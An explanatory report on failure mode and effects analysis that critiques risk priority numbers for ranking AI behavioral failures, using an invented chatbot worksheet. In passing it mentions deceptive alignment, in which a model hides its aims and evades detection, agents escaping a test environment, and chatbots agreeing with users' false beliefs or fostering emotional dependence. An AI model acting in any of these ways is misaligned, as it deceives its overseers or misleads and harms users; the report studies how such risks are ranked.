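# Weaknesses of risk priority numbers when they are used to rank AI behavioral failures

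## What a risk priority number is and how AI failures are scored with it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a product or process could fail and which failures deserve attention first. A team that knows the product lists its failure modes, which are the specific ways it could fail. For each failure mode, the team writes down the causes, effects and existing controls. They then rate, usually from 1 to 10, how severe the failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team works first on the failure modes with the highest RPNs.

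The method dates from the 1940s. Carmakers and aerospace firms use it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Since about 2020, researchers have also proposed it for AI systems. Reliability engineers have criticized the RPN for decades, mostly as applied to machines and factory processes. An AI system can do harm even when every part of it is working, so it is an open question whether these criticisms are more serious for AI.

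### From a military procedure to the car industry

Histories of FMEA usually start with MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure from 1949. But Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about when FMEA originated and which organization created it. Some say Ford invented it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then.

Failure modes and effects analysis spread from the military to NASA, which used it in the Apollo program to look for threats to crew safety, and then to Ford, which adopted it in the 1970s (Fakhravar, 2020, *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process*). Chrysler, Ford and General Motors issued a joint reference manual in 1993, then replaced the manual with a Society of Automotive Engineers standard that has separate parts for product design, manufacturing and assembly, and machinery (Carlson,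 McCullen and Miller, 1995, *Why SAE J1739?*).

The military version had no RPN. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which revised the 1949 procedure, analysts rank each failure mode by its probability and its severity, meaning its worst potential consequence. They also record how an operator would notice the failure, and use the term "undetectable failure" for a failure mode that no detection method would reveal to the operator. But detection doesn't affect the ranking. The RPN adds detection as a third factor and treats it as equal to severity, which matters a good deal for AI systems. The 1980 document also excludes software, but NASA has since described a software version of the analysis.

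### The worksheet and the ratings

The team doing the analysis records it in a table with a row for each failure mode. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) breaks the work into seven steps. The team lists the product's functions or the process's steps. For each one, it asks how it could go wrong (the failure mode), what would follow (the effect, rated for severity), why it would happen (the cause, rated for occurrence) and how anyone would notice (the control, rated for detection). It then multiplies the three ratings and draws up actions in order of the resulting scores.

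The same event can go in different columns, depending on whether the team starts from components or functions. In Fakhravar's example of a camera, a team analyzing components would list a damaged camera module as the failure mode, a bad circuit design or missing protective components as the causes, and "does not run" as the effect. If the team is analyzing functions, "does not run" becomes the failure mode.

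Teams take the ratings from tables that give a meaning to each number. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, use a set of tables that medical physicists wrote for radiation therapy. The scales run between these ends:

| Rating | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | No effect | Catastrophic |
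| Occurrence (O) | Failure unlikely, under 0.01% | Failures inevitable, over 5% |
| Detection (D) | Under 0.01% chance that the failure goes undetected | Over 20% chance that the failure goes undetected |

Any failure that happens more than one time in twenty gets the maximum occurrence rating of 10. Other tables rate occurrence by calendar time. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied hospital teams that used 5 for one occurrence every six months and 9 for one every three or four days. An occurrence rating of 5 has no meaning apart from its table, so RPNs from two organizations are comparable only if both used the same table.

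A high detection rating means that a failure is hard to catch, so the scale is easy to read backwards. Rismani and colleagues describe it as running from least to most likely to be detected. This is presumably a slip, because multiplying the ratings as they describe would then rank easily caught failures higher. Authors also differ on whether a failure must be caught before the product reaches a user or can be caught at any time after it occurs.

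With the ratings in hand the arithmetic is short:

RPN = S × O × D

Mercolli and colleagues score failures in a hospital process in which a machine learning model marks organs or tumors on a scan and a physician interprets the result. A hardware failure is rare, moderately serious and almost impossible to miss, so they give it an occurrence of 1, a severity of 5 and a detection rating of 1, for an RPN of 5. Input outside the range for which the model is valid gets 2, 5 and 3, for an RPN of 30. The model may also not be robust, meaning that small variations in the image can cause errors. Because they know nothing about the model's robustness, they choose cautious ratings of 3, 8 and 10. The resulting RPN of 240 is the highest of the three, so the hospital should address this failure first.

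They then point out that the hospital can lower the RPN without changing the model, because the RPN also depends on the people and checks around the model. If physicians reliably spot faulty output before they decide on a treatment, the detection rating falls. A fall from 10 to 2, for instance, would cut the RPN from 240 to 48.

Some organizations sort the list and work down from the top. Others set a threshold, say 100, and require action on every failure mode above it. Either way, the team rates the failure mode again after the fix to see whether the RPN has dropped far enough. Mercolli and colleagues recommend this procedure for hospitals that use machine learning, but they call the RPN "a rather uncertain figure of merit" and question whether simply multiplying the three ratings is meaningful.

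### When nothing is broken

An AI behavioral failure is harmful or unwanted conduct by an AI system in use, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. A component usually has a performance limit, and it fails when it goes outside that limit, as when a pump delivers too little pressure or a relay stays open. The Department of Defense required contractors to define failure this way, by performance parameters and allowable limits for each output. AI conduct seldom has such a limit. The same chatbot reply agreeing with a user can be appropriate or a failure, depending on whether the user is right.

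Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example in which no component appears to have failed when examined on its own. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. They conclude that a definition of failure for AI has to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions and privacy breaches, as well as wrong results.

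Whether an AI failure counts as behavioral depends partly on the definition. Pan and colleagues classify the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, mainly as a technical component failure. They have a separate class, "agentic conduct", for AI agents whose actions violate requirements such as authorization, honesty or privacy. Under the broader definition used here, the Air Canada case is also a behavioral failure because the harm came from what the chatbot told the customer.

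Behavior is also awkward to enter in the worksheet, because FMEA works up from individual components and a large AI model does not divide neatly into components. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that the functions of such a model are hard to assess "because the boundaries are not there anymore". Another practitioner instead listed what the product is for, such as logging food and informing users. That gives the team rows to fill in, but the rows then describe the product's uses rather than its parts.

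### Early proposals for AI

Several proposals to use FMEA on AI systems appeared at about the same time. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) makes it a stage of an internal ethics audit, before testing, so that the auditors know which risks to test first. The paper uses two invented clients as examples. One wants a tool that screens for child abuse, where a false alarm may break up a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile. The auditors notice that this seemingly harmless booth will fail most often for people who express emotion differently, including some people with autism.

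In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) adapted the method to fairness by identifying the user groups that a failure would affect and including a definition of fairness in the likelihood and severity ratings.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who dealt with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners liked the structure FMEA would give them but were less sure they could supply the ratings. One said that with many such concerns "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". These were first impressions after an introduction of about five minutes that used a car tire as its example, and none of the interviewees had expertise in reliability engineering. The doubt about likelihoods is still worth taking seriously because it came from people who assess such risks for a living.

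More recent work covers stranger failures, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) has a sample entry for it that lists severity as "catastrophic", occurrence as "low but non-zero", the chance of detection as "extremely low" and the resulting score as extreme. But ratings of 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection would give an RPN of only 100 out of a possible 1,000, and an occurrence rating of 2 would give 200. Pan and colleagues keep the worksheet but omit the ratings and the RPN. Their "AI-FMEA" lists a dozen failure modes, from hallucination to agents that escape a test environment, each with its causes, detection signals and controls.

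### A chatbot with three failure modes

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and its safety team has three failure modes on the worksheet. The ratings below are invented to illustrate the arguments.

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 4 | 8 | 6 | 192 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |

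The team might reason as follows. Wrong dosing advice can kill, but the chatbot seldom gives it, and a reviewer who sees it can check it against a reference book. The chatbot agrees with false beliefs all the time, which mostly does little damage but is harder to catch because the reviewer has to know that the belief is false. Emotional dependence is serious for the people it affects, but a reviewer could read any single conversation behind it and find nothing wrong.

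Sorted by RPN, emotional dependence comes first, agreement with false beliefs second and the dangerous dose last. With a threshold of 100, the team would have to act on the first two but not on the dangerous dose, which has by far the highest severity rating. This order may be right, since a rare failure that a reviewer can easily catch may well deserve less work than a common one that nobody sees. But the RPN alone is not enough to establish that, and the method's critics give three reasons to distrust the ranking.

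One criticism is that the ratings are ordinal. They show which of two failures is worse, but not by how much, so there is no sound basis for multiplying them. Shebl and colleagues call the practice "mathematically flawed". Another criticism is that the product can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The last is that different teams might rate the same chatbot differently.

All three also apply to cars and hospital wards, but the bottom row of the table shows why they may be worse for AI. Emotional dependence is a cumulative harm that arises from many interactions, each of which may look harmless alone, so it is not obvious whether "occurrence" should count messages, conversations or people. Its detection rating depends on the company's logging regime, which covers what the company records about use, how long it keeps the records, whether it can link one user's sessions, and who or what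 reviews them. The practitioners in the study by Rismani and colleagues had met both difficulties. Their tests could not capture diffuse, long-term effects, and after launch they had no rigorous way to find such risks unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

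## Why multiplying ordinal ratings is not a measurement

A team that rates an engine stall at 8 for severity and a rattle at 4 is claiming that the stall is worse, but probably not that it is exactly twice as bad. The RPN formula still counts it as twice as bad, and whether that is legitimate depends on the kind of scale the ratings form.

### Kinds of scale

The usual classification comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members could not agree on what measurement was. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, replied that there are several kinds. To tell them apart, one asks how far the numbers can change before the scale stops doing its job. Three of his kinds matter for the RPN:

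| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted relabeling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and distance | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, distance and ratio, with a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

Statements such as "twice as much" make sense only on a ratio scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

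Measurement theorists turned this idea into a test. Open Measure's *Meaningful Statement using Scales* quotes a 1979 definition by the mathematician Fred Roberts, under which a statement is meaningful if switching to another acceptable version of the scale never changes whether the statement is true. A meaningful statement can still be false. For example, a man's claim to be twice as tall as a 20-meter obelisk is meaningful because it is false in meters, feet and every other unit.

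Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells an example in which Roberts applied the test to averages. Three people in one group each get a rating of 4 on a five-point scale, and three people in a second group get 5, 4 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3.33. If the five points are relabeled 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, which keeps their order, the averages become 100 and 101, and the second group is ahead. If the ratings only give an order, we can't tell from either pair of averages which group is better.

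### Relabeling the chatbot's ratings

The argument against the RPN has the same shape. It rests on three premises:

1. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings carry order and nothing else.
2. Any relabeling that keeps the order is therefore permitted.
3. Some of those relabelings change which of two RPNs is larger.

If all three hold, "this failure mode has the higher RPN" is not a meaningful statement about risk.

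One example is enough to prove that relabeling can change the ranking. For the chatbot with three failure modes, we can replace each severity rating s with 2^(s − 1), so that the labels run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and leave occurrence and detection unchanged. The last column of the table below uses a different relabeling, in which severities 1 to 8 become 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.7, while 9 and 10 keep their labels.

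| Failure mode | S | O × D | RPN | RPN, doubling labels | RPN, compressed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 9 | 8 | 72 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 9 × 8 = 72 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 4 | 48 | 192 | 8 × 48 = 384 | 1.3 × 48 = 62.4 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 6 | 40 | 240 | 32 × 40 = 1,280 | 1.5 × 40 = 60 |

The dangerous dose moves from last place to first with both the doubling labels and the compressed labels. The compressed labels reverse the whole ranking, even though each is still between 1 and 10. Only the labels have changed, not the chatbot or anyone's judgment about which harms are worse. Relabeling also changes how many failure modes exceed a threshold. Two have an RPN over 100 with the usual labels, three with the doubling labels and none with the compressed ones.

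Even if the steps between ratings were equal, the ranking would still depend on how the team numbered the scale. Suppose the team numbered severity from 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10, which is a permitted change on an interval scale. The RPNs would be 152, 672 and 640, and agreement with false beliefs would now rank above emotional dependence.

Organizations number their scales differently. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011), a statistician's column for a quality-control magazine, describes a client that used four levels numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9. One of Wheeler's readers uses only 1, 3 and 9. With the reader's numbering, a failure rated high on one scale and low on the other two scores 9, and so does a failure rated medium on two scales and low on the third. If the same three levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first failure scores 3 and the second scores 4.

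A more sophisticated formula would not solve this problem. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) deals with the case where each input has its own ordinal scale and anyone may relabel each scale separately. For scales that run over an open interval of real numbers, some relabeling will change a formula's comparisons unless the formula uses only one input or gives everything the same score. Adding and averaging therefore fail, as multiplying does. The theorem covers only formulas that yield a single number, so it does not rule out sorting by severity and using the other ratings only to break ties, which is roughly what Wheeler recommends.

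For ratio scales, by contrast, Marichal and Mesiar report that the continuous formulas that pass are exactly those that multiply the inputs, each raised to some power. So multiplication itself is valid, and a team could multiply all three factors if severity were a sum of money and the other two were probabilities.

### What the ratings carry besides order

The premise that the ratings carry only order is open to challenge, especially for occurrence. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces a table from the Automotive Industry Action Group, a trade association, that gives a failure probability for each occurrence rating. A 10 means about 10%, a 9 about 5%, an 8 about 2%, a 5 about 0.05% and a 2 at most 0.0001%. A team that uses this table knows roughly how likely its failures are, as well as their order, and would lose that information if it relabeled the ratings arbitrarily.

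But these probabilities also show that the ratings are poorly suited to multiplication. Going from 10 to 5 halves the rating, but the failure rate falls by a factor of 200. Going from 4 to 5 raises the RPN by a quarter, but the failure rate rises fivefold. If the chatbot team borrowed this table, its occurrence ratings of 8 for false beliefs and 5 for dependence would stand for 2% and 0.05%. The first rate is 40 times the second, but the first rating is only 1.6 times the second. If the team used these rates in place of the occurrence ratings and left the other two ratings unchanged, agreement with false beliefs would rank first by a factor of 20. An anchored scale therefore gives the team a reason to use the rates themselves, but it doesn't justify the RPN.

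Some tables lack such anchors. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) describes one of these as among the most used. In that table, an occurrence rating of 3 means "very few failures likely", 4 means "few" and 5 means an "occasional number". A severity rating of 3 means a slightly annoyed customer, and 10 means a hazardous effect. Franceschini and Galetto call treating these verbal grades as quantities an arbitrary "promotion". They add that multiplying the ratings assumes that a given number stands for the same level of danger on all three scales.

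Severity is the harder problem. Relabeling the chatbot's ratings changed only severity, so exact failure rates for occurrence and exact miss rates for detection would not have prevented it.

A team may still know something about severity beyond its order. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) defines the difference between ordinal and interval scales by what researchers believe about them, and concludes that the division is too coarse. In the chatbot example, the dangerous dose scores 8 times the value assigned to severity 9, and emotional dependence scores 40 times the value assigned to severity 6. The dose therefore outranks dependence whenever a 9 counts for more than five times as much as a 6. With the usual values of 9 and 6, it counts for only 1.5 times as much. If the team is confident that a potentially fatal error is less than five times as bad as emotional dependence,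 it can keep dependence above the dose without knowing the exact ratio. Many people would put the ratio well above five, but the worksheet doesn't require the team to estimate it.

### If the ratings are logarithms

A more specific defense is that people rate by orders of magnitude, so that the scales are roughly logarithmic. Suppose each step up any of the three scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor k. The loss is then proportional to k^S, the failure rate to k^O and the chance of missing the failure to k^D. Multiplying these real quantities gives

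k^S × k^O × k^D = k^(S + O + D)

so the team should rank its failures by the sum of the ratings, and multiplying the ratings is a mistake. Compare a failure rated (10, 1, 1) with one rated (3, 3, 3). The sums are 12 and 9. If each step is worth a factor of 10, the failure rated (10, 1, 1) is a thousand times the larger risk. The RPN ranks it lower, at 10 against 27.

The international standards body for electrical engineering added alternative ways of calculating the RPN to its FMEA standard (IEC, 2018). One of them adds the three factors instead of multiplying them. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) explain in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that this sum is for cases where a team can quantify the factors on a logarithmic scale.

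Few tables meet that condition closely. On the carmakers' table, a one-step rise in the occurrence rating can mean anything from a 2-fold to a roughly 10-fold increase in frequency, and the severity column has no common unit. Some severity levels give the share of products that a factory must scrap or rework, while the top two describe danger to the operator. Still, adding the ratings instead of multiplying them does not always change the ranking. The chatbot's sums are 15 for the dose, 18 for false beliefs and 19 for dependence, which puts the three failures in the same order as their RPNs do.

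### The dispute over Stevens's rule

Some statisticians reject the idea that the type of scale should decide which calculations people may do. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that designers of statistical software were adopting Stevens's categories without addressing criticisms as old as the categories. Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *Against Prohibition*, used a Bayesian analysis to work out when averages of ordinal ratings can support a conclusion.

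Stevens acknowledged that psychologists routinely took averages on ordinal scales, and he saw a "pragmatic sanction" for this because the results were often fruitful. He warned only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. An RPN could in principle be justified in the same way, but someone would have to show that teams that follow it prevent more harm than teams that don't. Unequal steps are also a bigger worry for RPNs than for surveys, since the steps on the carmakers' occurrence scale differ by a factor of about five.

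In *Measured Inference* (2025), the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes a middle position that fits the RPN well, separating claims about numbers on a particular scale from claims about the world. He imagines a chief executive who asks employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7, and finds that men average 3.2 and women 2.1. She can conclude that the two sets of answers differ, but she needs further assumptions or more data to conclude that men and women differ in their attitudes or in how they will behave.

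In the same way, it is true that dependence scores 240 and the dose scores 72 on the company's worksheet. But to decide what to fix, the safety team needs to know whether dependence is the bigger risk in the chatbot. Critics can allow the multiplication of ordinal ratings and still object that the scores don't support that conclusion.

### Rankings that survive any relabeling

Ordinal data can sometimes support a conclusion about averages. Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a race in which every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other. The finishing positions are only ordinal, but they show that the winning team had the faster average time.

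In FMEA, one failure mode dominates another if its ratings are at least as high on all three scales. The dominant mode's RPN can never be lower, because all the ratings are positive and increasing any factor in a product of positive numbers increases the product. This holds for any set of positive labels that preserves the order of the ratings.

How much this helps depends on the worksheet. In the hospital example from Mercolli and colleagues, poor robustness dominates input outside the model's valid range, which dominates the hardware failure. The ranking is therefore sound, and the hospital could have reached it without multiplying the ratings.

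By contrast, none of the chatbot's three failure modes dominates another, because the dangerous dose has the highest severity rating, agreement with false beliefs the highest occurrence rating and emotional dependence the highest detection rating. Their ranking therefore comes entirely from the choice of labels. *Criticality Assessment Methods*, from the software company PTC, describes a method that builds on dominance, though only for severity and occurrence. Every failure mode that no other dominates gets a rank of 1, the next layer gets a rank of 2, and so on. All three of the chatbot's failure modes would get a 1. If every combination of three ratings were equally likely, dominance would settle the order of only about one pair of failure modes in three.

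### Wheeler's rejection and the practitioners' reply

Wheeler draws the harshest conclusion, calling any RPN "nonsense squared" because multiplication needs a ratio scale and the ratings are ordinal. He does not think that fewer levels or better wording would help. He writes that people who say the method works for them may well have succeeded, but not because of the RPN. He does not object to the three ratings themselves, or to using them at the design stage.

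The engineers who replied to his column mostly defended the exercise rather than the arithmetic. One complained that people keep arguing about scoring while they describe failure modes, causes and controls so badly that no scoring method could help. He sees the point as thinking hard about the risks and what to do about them. Another wrote that the RPN is "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it", and that a failure that threatens life gets attention whatever its other ratings. A product developer sorts failures into three severity classes and uses RPNs only within each class, which would put the chatbot's dangerous dose first.

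Changing the labels on a severity scale can change which of two failures has the higher RPN. The length of an inch is also arbitrary, but switching to centimeters never changes which of two planks is longer. One reader missed this difference when defending the numbers on the ground that measurement always begins with convention ("Who decided an inch was an inch?").

The claim that the number only prompts discussion is a better defense, and Wheeler concedes part of it. He never uses FMEA himself, but he wrote in reply that working through one before production, when there are no data, can show whether a team has overlooked something and "beats the alternative of doing nothing". Ciani and colleagues compared several alternative formulas and found that each fixed some of the RPN's faults but worsened others or introduced new ones, so they consider the classical version still suitable in many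 real cases.

These replies are convincing for a team that reads and debates the whole worksheet, but not for one that must act on every RPN above 100 and may ignore the rest, because that team decides by the number alone. A ranking also influences discussion just by putting some items at the top of the page.

### Failure rates for AI behavior

Manufacturers can sometimes replace the occurrence rating with a real failure rate, but many have no record of failures. PTC's *Criticality Analysis* presents the RPN as a qualitative method for when failure-rate data are missing. A reader of Flaig's *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2015), another critical column, wrote that a team rating a new process can estimate occurrence from experience if it knows similar systems. Otherwise, the reader said, the team tends to give high ratings to be safe, until everything on the worksheet looks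 like a high risk and the ranking is useless.

An AI company is in much the same position before it releases a new kind of product. The practitioner who told Rismani and colleagues that a concern might be 10% or 90% likely would have had to rate it 10 on the carmakers' table either way, because 10 is the top rating and stands for a likelihood of about 10%.

After release, it can be easier to estimate how often a failure occurs than it is in manufacturing, at least for behaviors that a reviewer can recognize in a single conversation. If a chatbot agrees with a false belief in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 cases. Rare failures require much larger samples. An occurrence rating of 2 on the carmakers' table means less than once in a million. To be 95% confident that dangerous dosing advice is that rare, a team would need about three million randomly chosen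 conversations without a single case. It would have to automate the review, and the estimate would then depend on the automated reviewer's accuracy.

Such a rate may also go out of date quickly. A factory that makes the same pump as last year can reasonably expect a similar failure rate, but an operator has less reason to expect this if it has retrained its model or its users have started asking about different things. Emotional dependence may involve no single event to count, and deceptive alignment consists partly in avoiding detection.

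So AI teams will more often lack trustworthy failure rates on which to base occurrence ratings, though not for every behavior. Without those rates, a team cannot replace its occurrence ratings with real probabilities or check whether the ratings are close enough to logarithms of the rates to be added. That makes the problem harder to fix, but the ordinal objection itself is no more serious for a chatbot than for a car, because the choice of severity labels alone can reverse a ranking of failures for either.

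## How the ranking can come out in the wrong order

Relabeling a severity scale can reorder a worksheet, but it doesn't show which order is right. To call a ranking wrong, critics need a standard, and they usually choose expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. By that standard, the RPN puts two failure modes in the wrong order when the one with the higher RPN has the lower expected loss.

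Engineers also use "rank reversal" to mean a change in order caused by switching to a different rating table or number of levels, even though the failures are the same.

The term can also mean that two items change places because someone added or removed another item. This can't happen with RPNs, because the team computes each product from its own row, but it can happen with some proposed replacements. Ciani and colleagues list several analyses that use TOPSIS, which scores items by how close they are to an ideal. In the standard version, the ideal consists of the best values in the list, so a new row can move the ideal and change which of two old rows is closer to it.

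### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

Some of the RPN's faults can be seen without any data about risk. The reliability engineer John Bowles described them in 2003. In the journal version of his critique, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), he called the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but Shebl and colleagues report Bowles's finding that they give only 120 different products. The other 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur as RPNs. For instance, no RPN is a multiple of 11, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. The possible values also cluster at the low end. In *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Brennan (2017) gives the median as 105 and notes that only 6% of the values are above 500.

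The gaps between possible RPNs do not put failures in the wrong order. They mislead a team only if it treats differences between RPNs as amounts of risk. A fall from 700 to 648 looks far larger than a fall from 81 to 80, but in both cases the RPN has dropped to the next possible value.

Ties are more serious. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings, and only six values come from a single combination. Wheeler used the car industry's manual to show what a tie can conceal. Two of the 15 combinations that score 360 are:

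| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety hazard that strikes without warning | 10 | 9 | 4 | 360 |
| Flaw in fit and finish | 4 | 9 | 10 | 360 |

In the version of the manual that Wheeler used, an occurrence rating of 9 means that a problem affects about one vehicle in three. Engineers have a moderately good chance of catching the hazard at the design stage and no chance of catching the cosmetic flaw. If the flaw's occurrence rating rose to 10, its RPN would be 400 and it would outrank the hazard. A separate rule for threats to life would put the hazard first, but then the rule would be setting the priority rather than the RPN.

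A one-point change in a rating also affects some RPNs more than others, because it changes the RPN by the product of the other two ratings. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give an RPN of 192, and so do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first RPN and only 24 to the second. On the chatbot's worksheet, an extra point of severity would add 8 to the RPN for the dangerous dose, 40 for emotional dependence and 48 for agreement with false beliefs. If one team member persuaded the others to raise the severity of agreement with false beliefs from 4 to 5, that failure would tie with emotional dependence at 240.

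Ciani and colleagues recommend five or fewer levels for each rating, partly because teams often can't tell ten apart. Five levels give 30 different products from 125 combinations, or 24%, compared with 12% for ten levels. That reduces the share of ties, but the team must give the same rating to failures that it could have told apart on a longer scale.

### New tables, new order

Brennan compares occurrence tables from different industries. A failure rate of 1 in 20 gets an 8 in both a generic table and a marine one, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 gets a 4 in the generic table and a 5 in the marine table. That difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose one failure happens 1 time in 20 and has a severity of 4 and a detection rating of 5, while another happens 1 time in 1,000 and has a severity of 9 and a detection rating of 4. Their RPNs are 160 and 144 with the generic table, but 160 and 180 with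 the marine table.

The number of levels in the rating scale can also change the order. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, retells an example in which analysts rate two bioterrorism agents from 1 to 6 on three factors. Agent A gets 3, 3 and 6, and agent B gets 4, 4 and 4. The products are 54 and 64, so agent B ranks first (Rozell prints 36 instead of 54, which doesn't affect the order). If the analysts merge the six levels into low, medium and high, numbered 1, 2 and 3, agent A gets 2, 2 and 3 and agent B gets 2, 2 and 2. The products are now 12 and 8, so agent A ranks first.

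The ranking can even depend on whether high or low scores mean worse failures. Most organizations give worse failures higher numbers, but some do the opposite and treat the lowest score as the most urgent. On two ten-point scales where higher is worse, a failure rated 3 and 8 has a product of 24 and one rated 5 and 5 has a product of 25, so the second is slightly more urgent. If the organization reverses both scales, the ratings become 8 and 3 for the first failure and 6 and 6 for the second. The products are then 24 and 36, and the first failure is more urgent because its product is lower.

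JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarizes work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, reports that 5 of the 30 papers they examined used descending scores. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes a drilling example in which reversing the scale alone changed whether "severe losses" ranked above a blowout.

### Comparing the RPN with expected loss

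The figures below are invented quantities for the chatbot's failures, chosen so that the failure mode with the higher rating on the worksheet always has the higher quantity. "Harm" is in arbitrary units, where 1 is the harm from a typical uncorrected false belief.

| Failure mode | RPN | Chance per conversation | Harm if missed | Chance of missing it | Expected loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
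| Dangerous advice on a medicine dose | 72 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 192 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Emotional dependence built up over months | 240 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.0016 |

Ranking the failures by expected loss reverses the RPN order. The dangerous dose has the lowest RPN, but its expected loss is more than six times that of emotional dependence, which has the highest RPN.

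The ratings shrink the real differences between failures, and they shrink differences in harm much more than differences in the chance of missing a failure. The harms differ by a factor of 100,000, but the highest severity rating is only 2.25 times the lowest. The chances of missing a failure differ by a factor of 8, and the highest detection rating is twice the lowest. So detection influences the RPN almost as much as severity does, although it affects the expected loss far less.

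Other harm figures that fit the worksheet equally well would preserve the RPN order. If a dangerous dose did 1,000 units of harm and dependence did 400, the expected losses would be 0.0001 for the dose, 0.004 for false beliefs and 0.032 for dependence. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the dose comes first only if its harm is more than 40,000 times that of a false belief. A team that has only the ratings can't tell whether the RPN order matches the order of expected losses.

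The mechanical engineers Kmenta and Ishii made the general argument in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*. As Brennan explains it, they assumed in the RPN's favor that each occurrence rating corresponds to a probability, each severity rating to a cost, and each detection rating to a probability of not detecting the failure. They found that, even under these assumptions, failures with the same RPN can have different expected costs, and failures with the same expected cost can have different RPNs.

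The two combinations that tie at 192 show how large the discrepancy can be. In the car industry table that Brennan reproduces, a severity of 3 covers a squeak or rattle that an average customer would notice, and an 8 means that the vehicle won't run. An occurrence rating of 8 means 1 in 8, and a 3 means 1 in 15,000. The detection ratings are equal, but the rattle is 1,875 times as frequent as the breakdown. If the rattle costs $20, the breakdown would have to cost $37,500 for the two to have the same expected cost. At a more plausible $2,000, the rattle's expected cost is about 19 times the breakdown's. Putting more weight on severity would not fix the ranking, because the RPN gives too little weight to the common failure here, whereas it gave too little to the rare one in the chatbot example.

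Brennan also describes a comparison that von Ahsen made at a car parts supplier in 2008. A failure with an RPN of 112 had a higher cost-based score than one with an RPN of 168. Another failure with an RPN of 112 had less than a quarter of the first failure's score. The comparison is evidence that reversals occur outside invented examples, but only mild evidence, because the supplier's staff found the cost formula too difficult and used a simplified version based on ranks.

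Expected loss is also open to dispute as a standard. Rozell mentions critics who consider probabilities and expected values too narrow a description of risk, and a company might reasonably want to spend more on preventing one death than on preventing many annoyances with the same total harm. But that preference would move the dangerous dose even higher on the list, so it wouldn't justify the RPN order in the chatbot example.

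### When a ranking does worse than chance

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a ranking that is sometimes wrong isn't always better than no ranking. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority, often a color, to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. If frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

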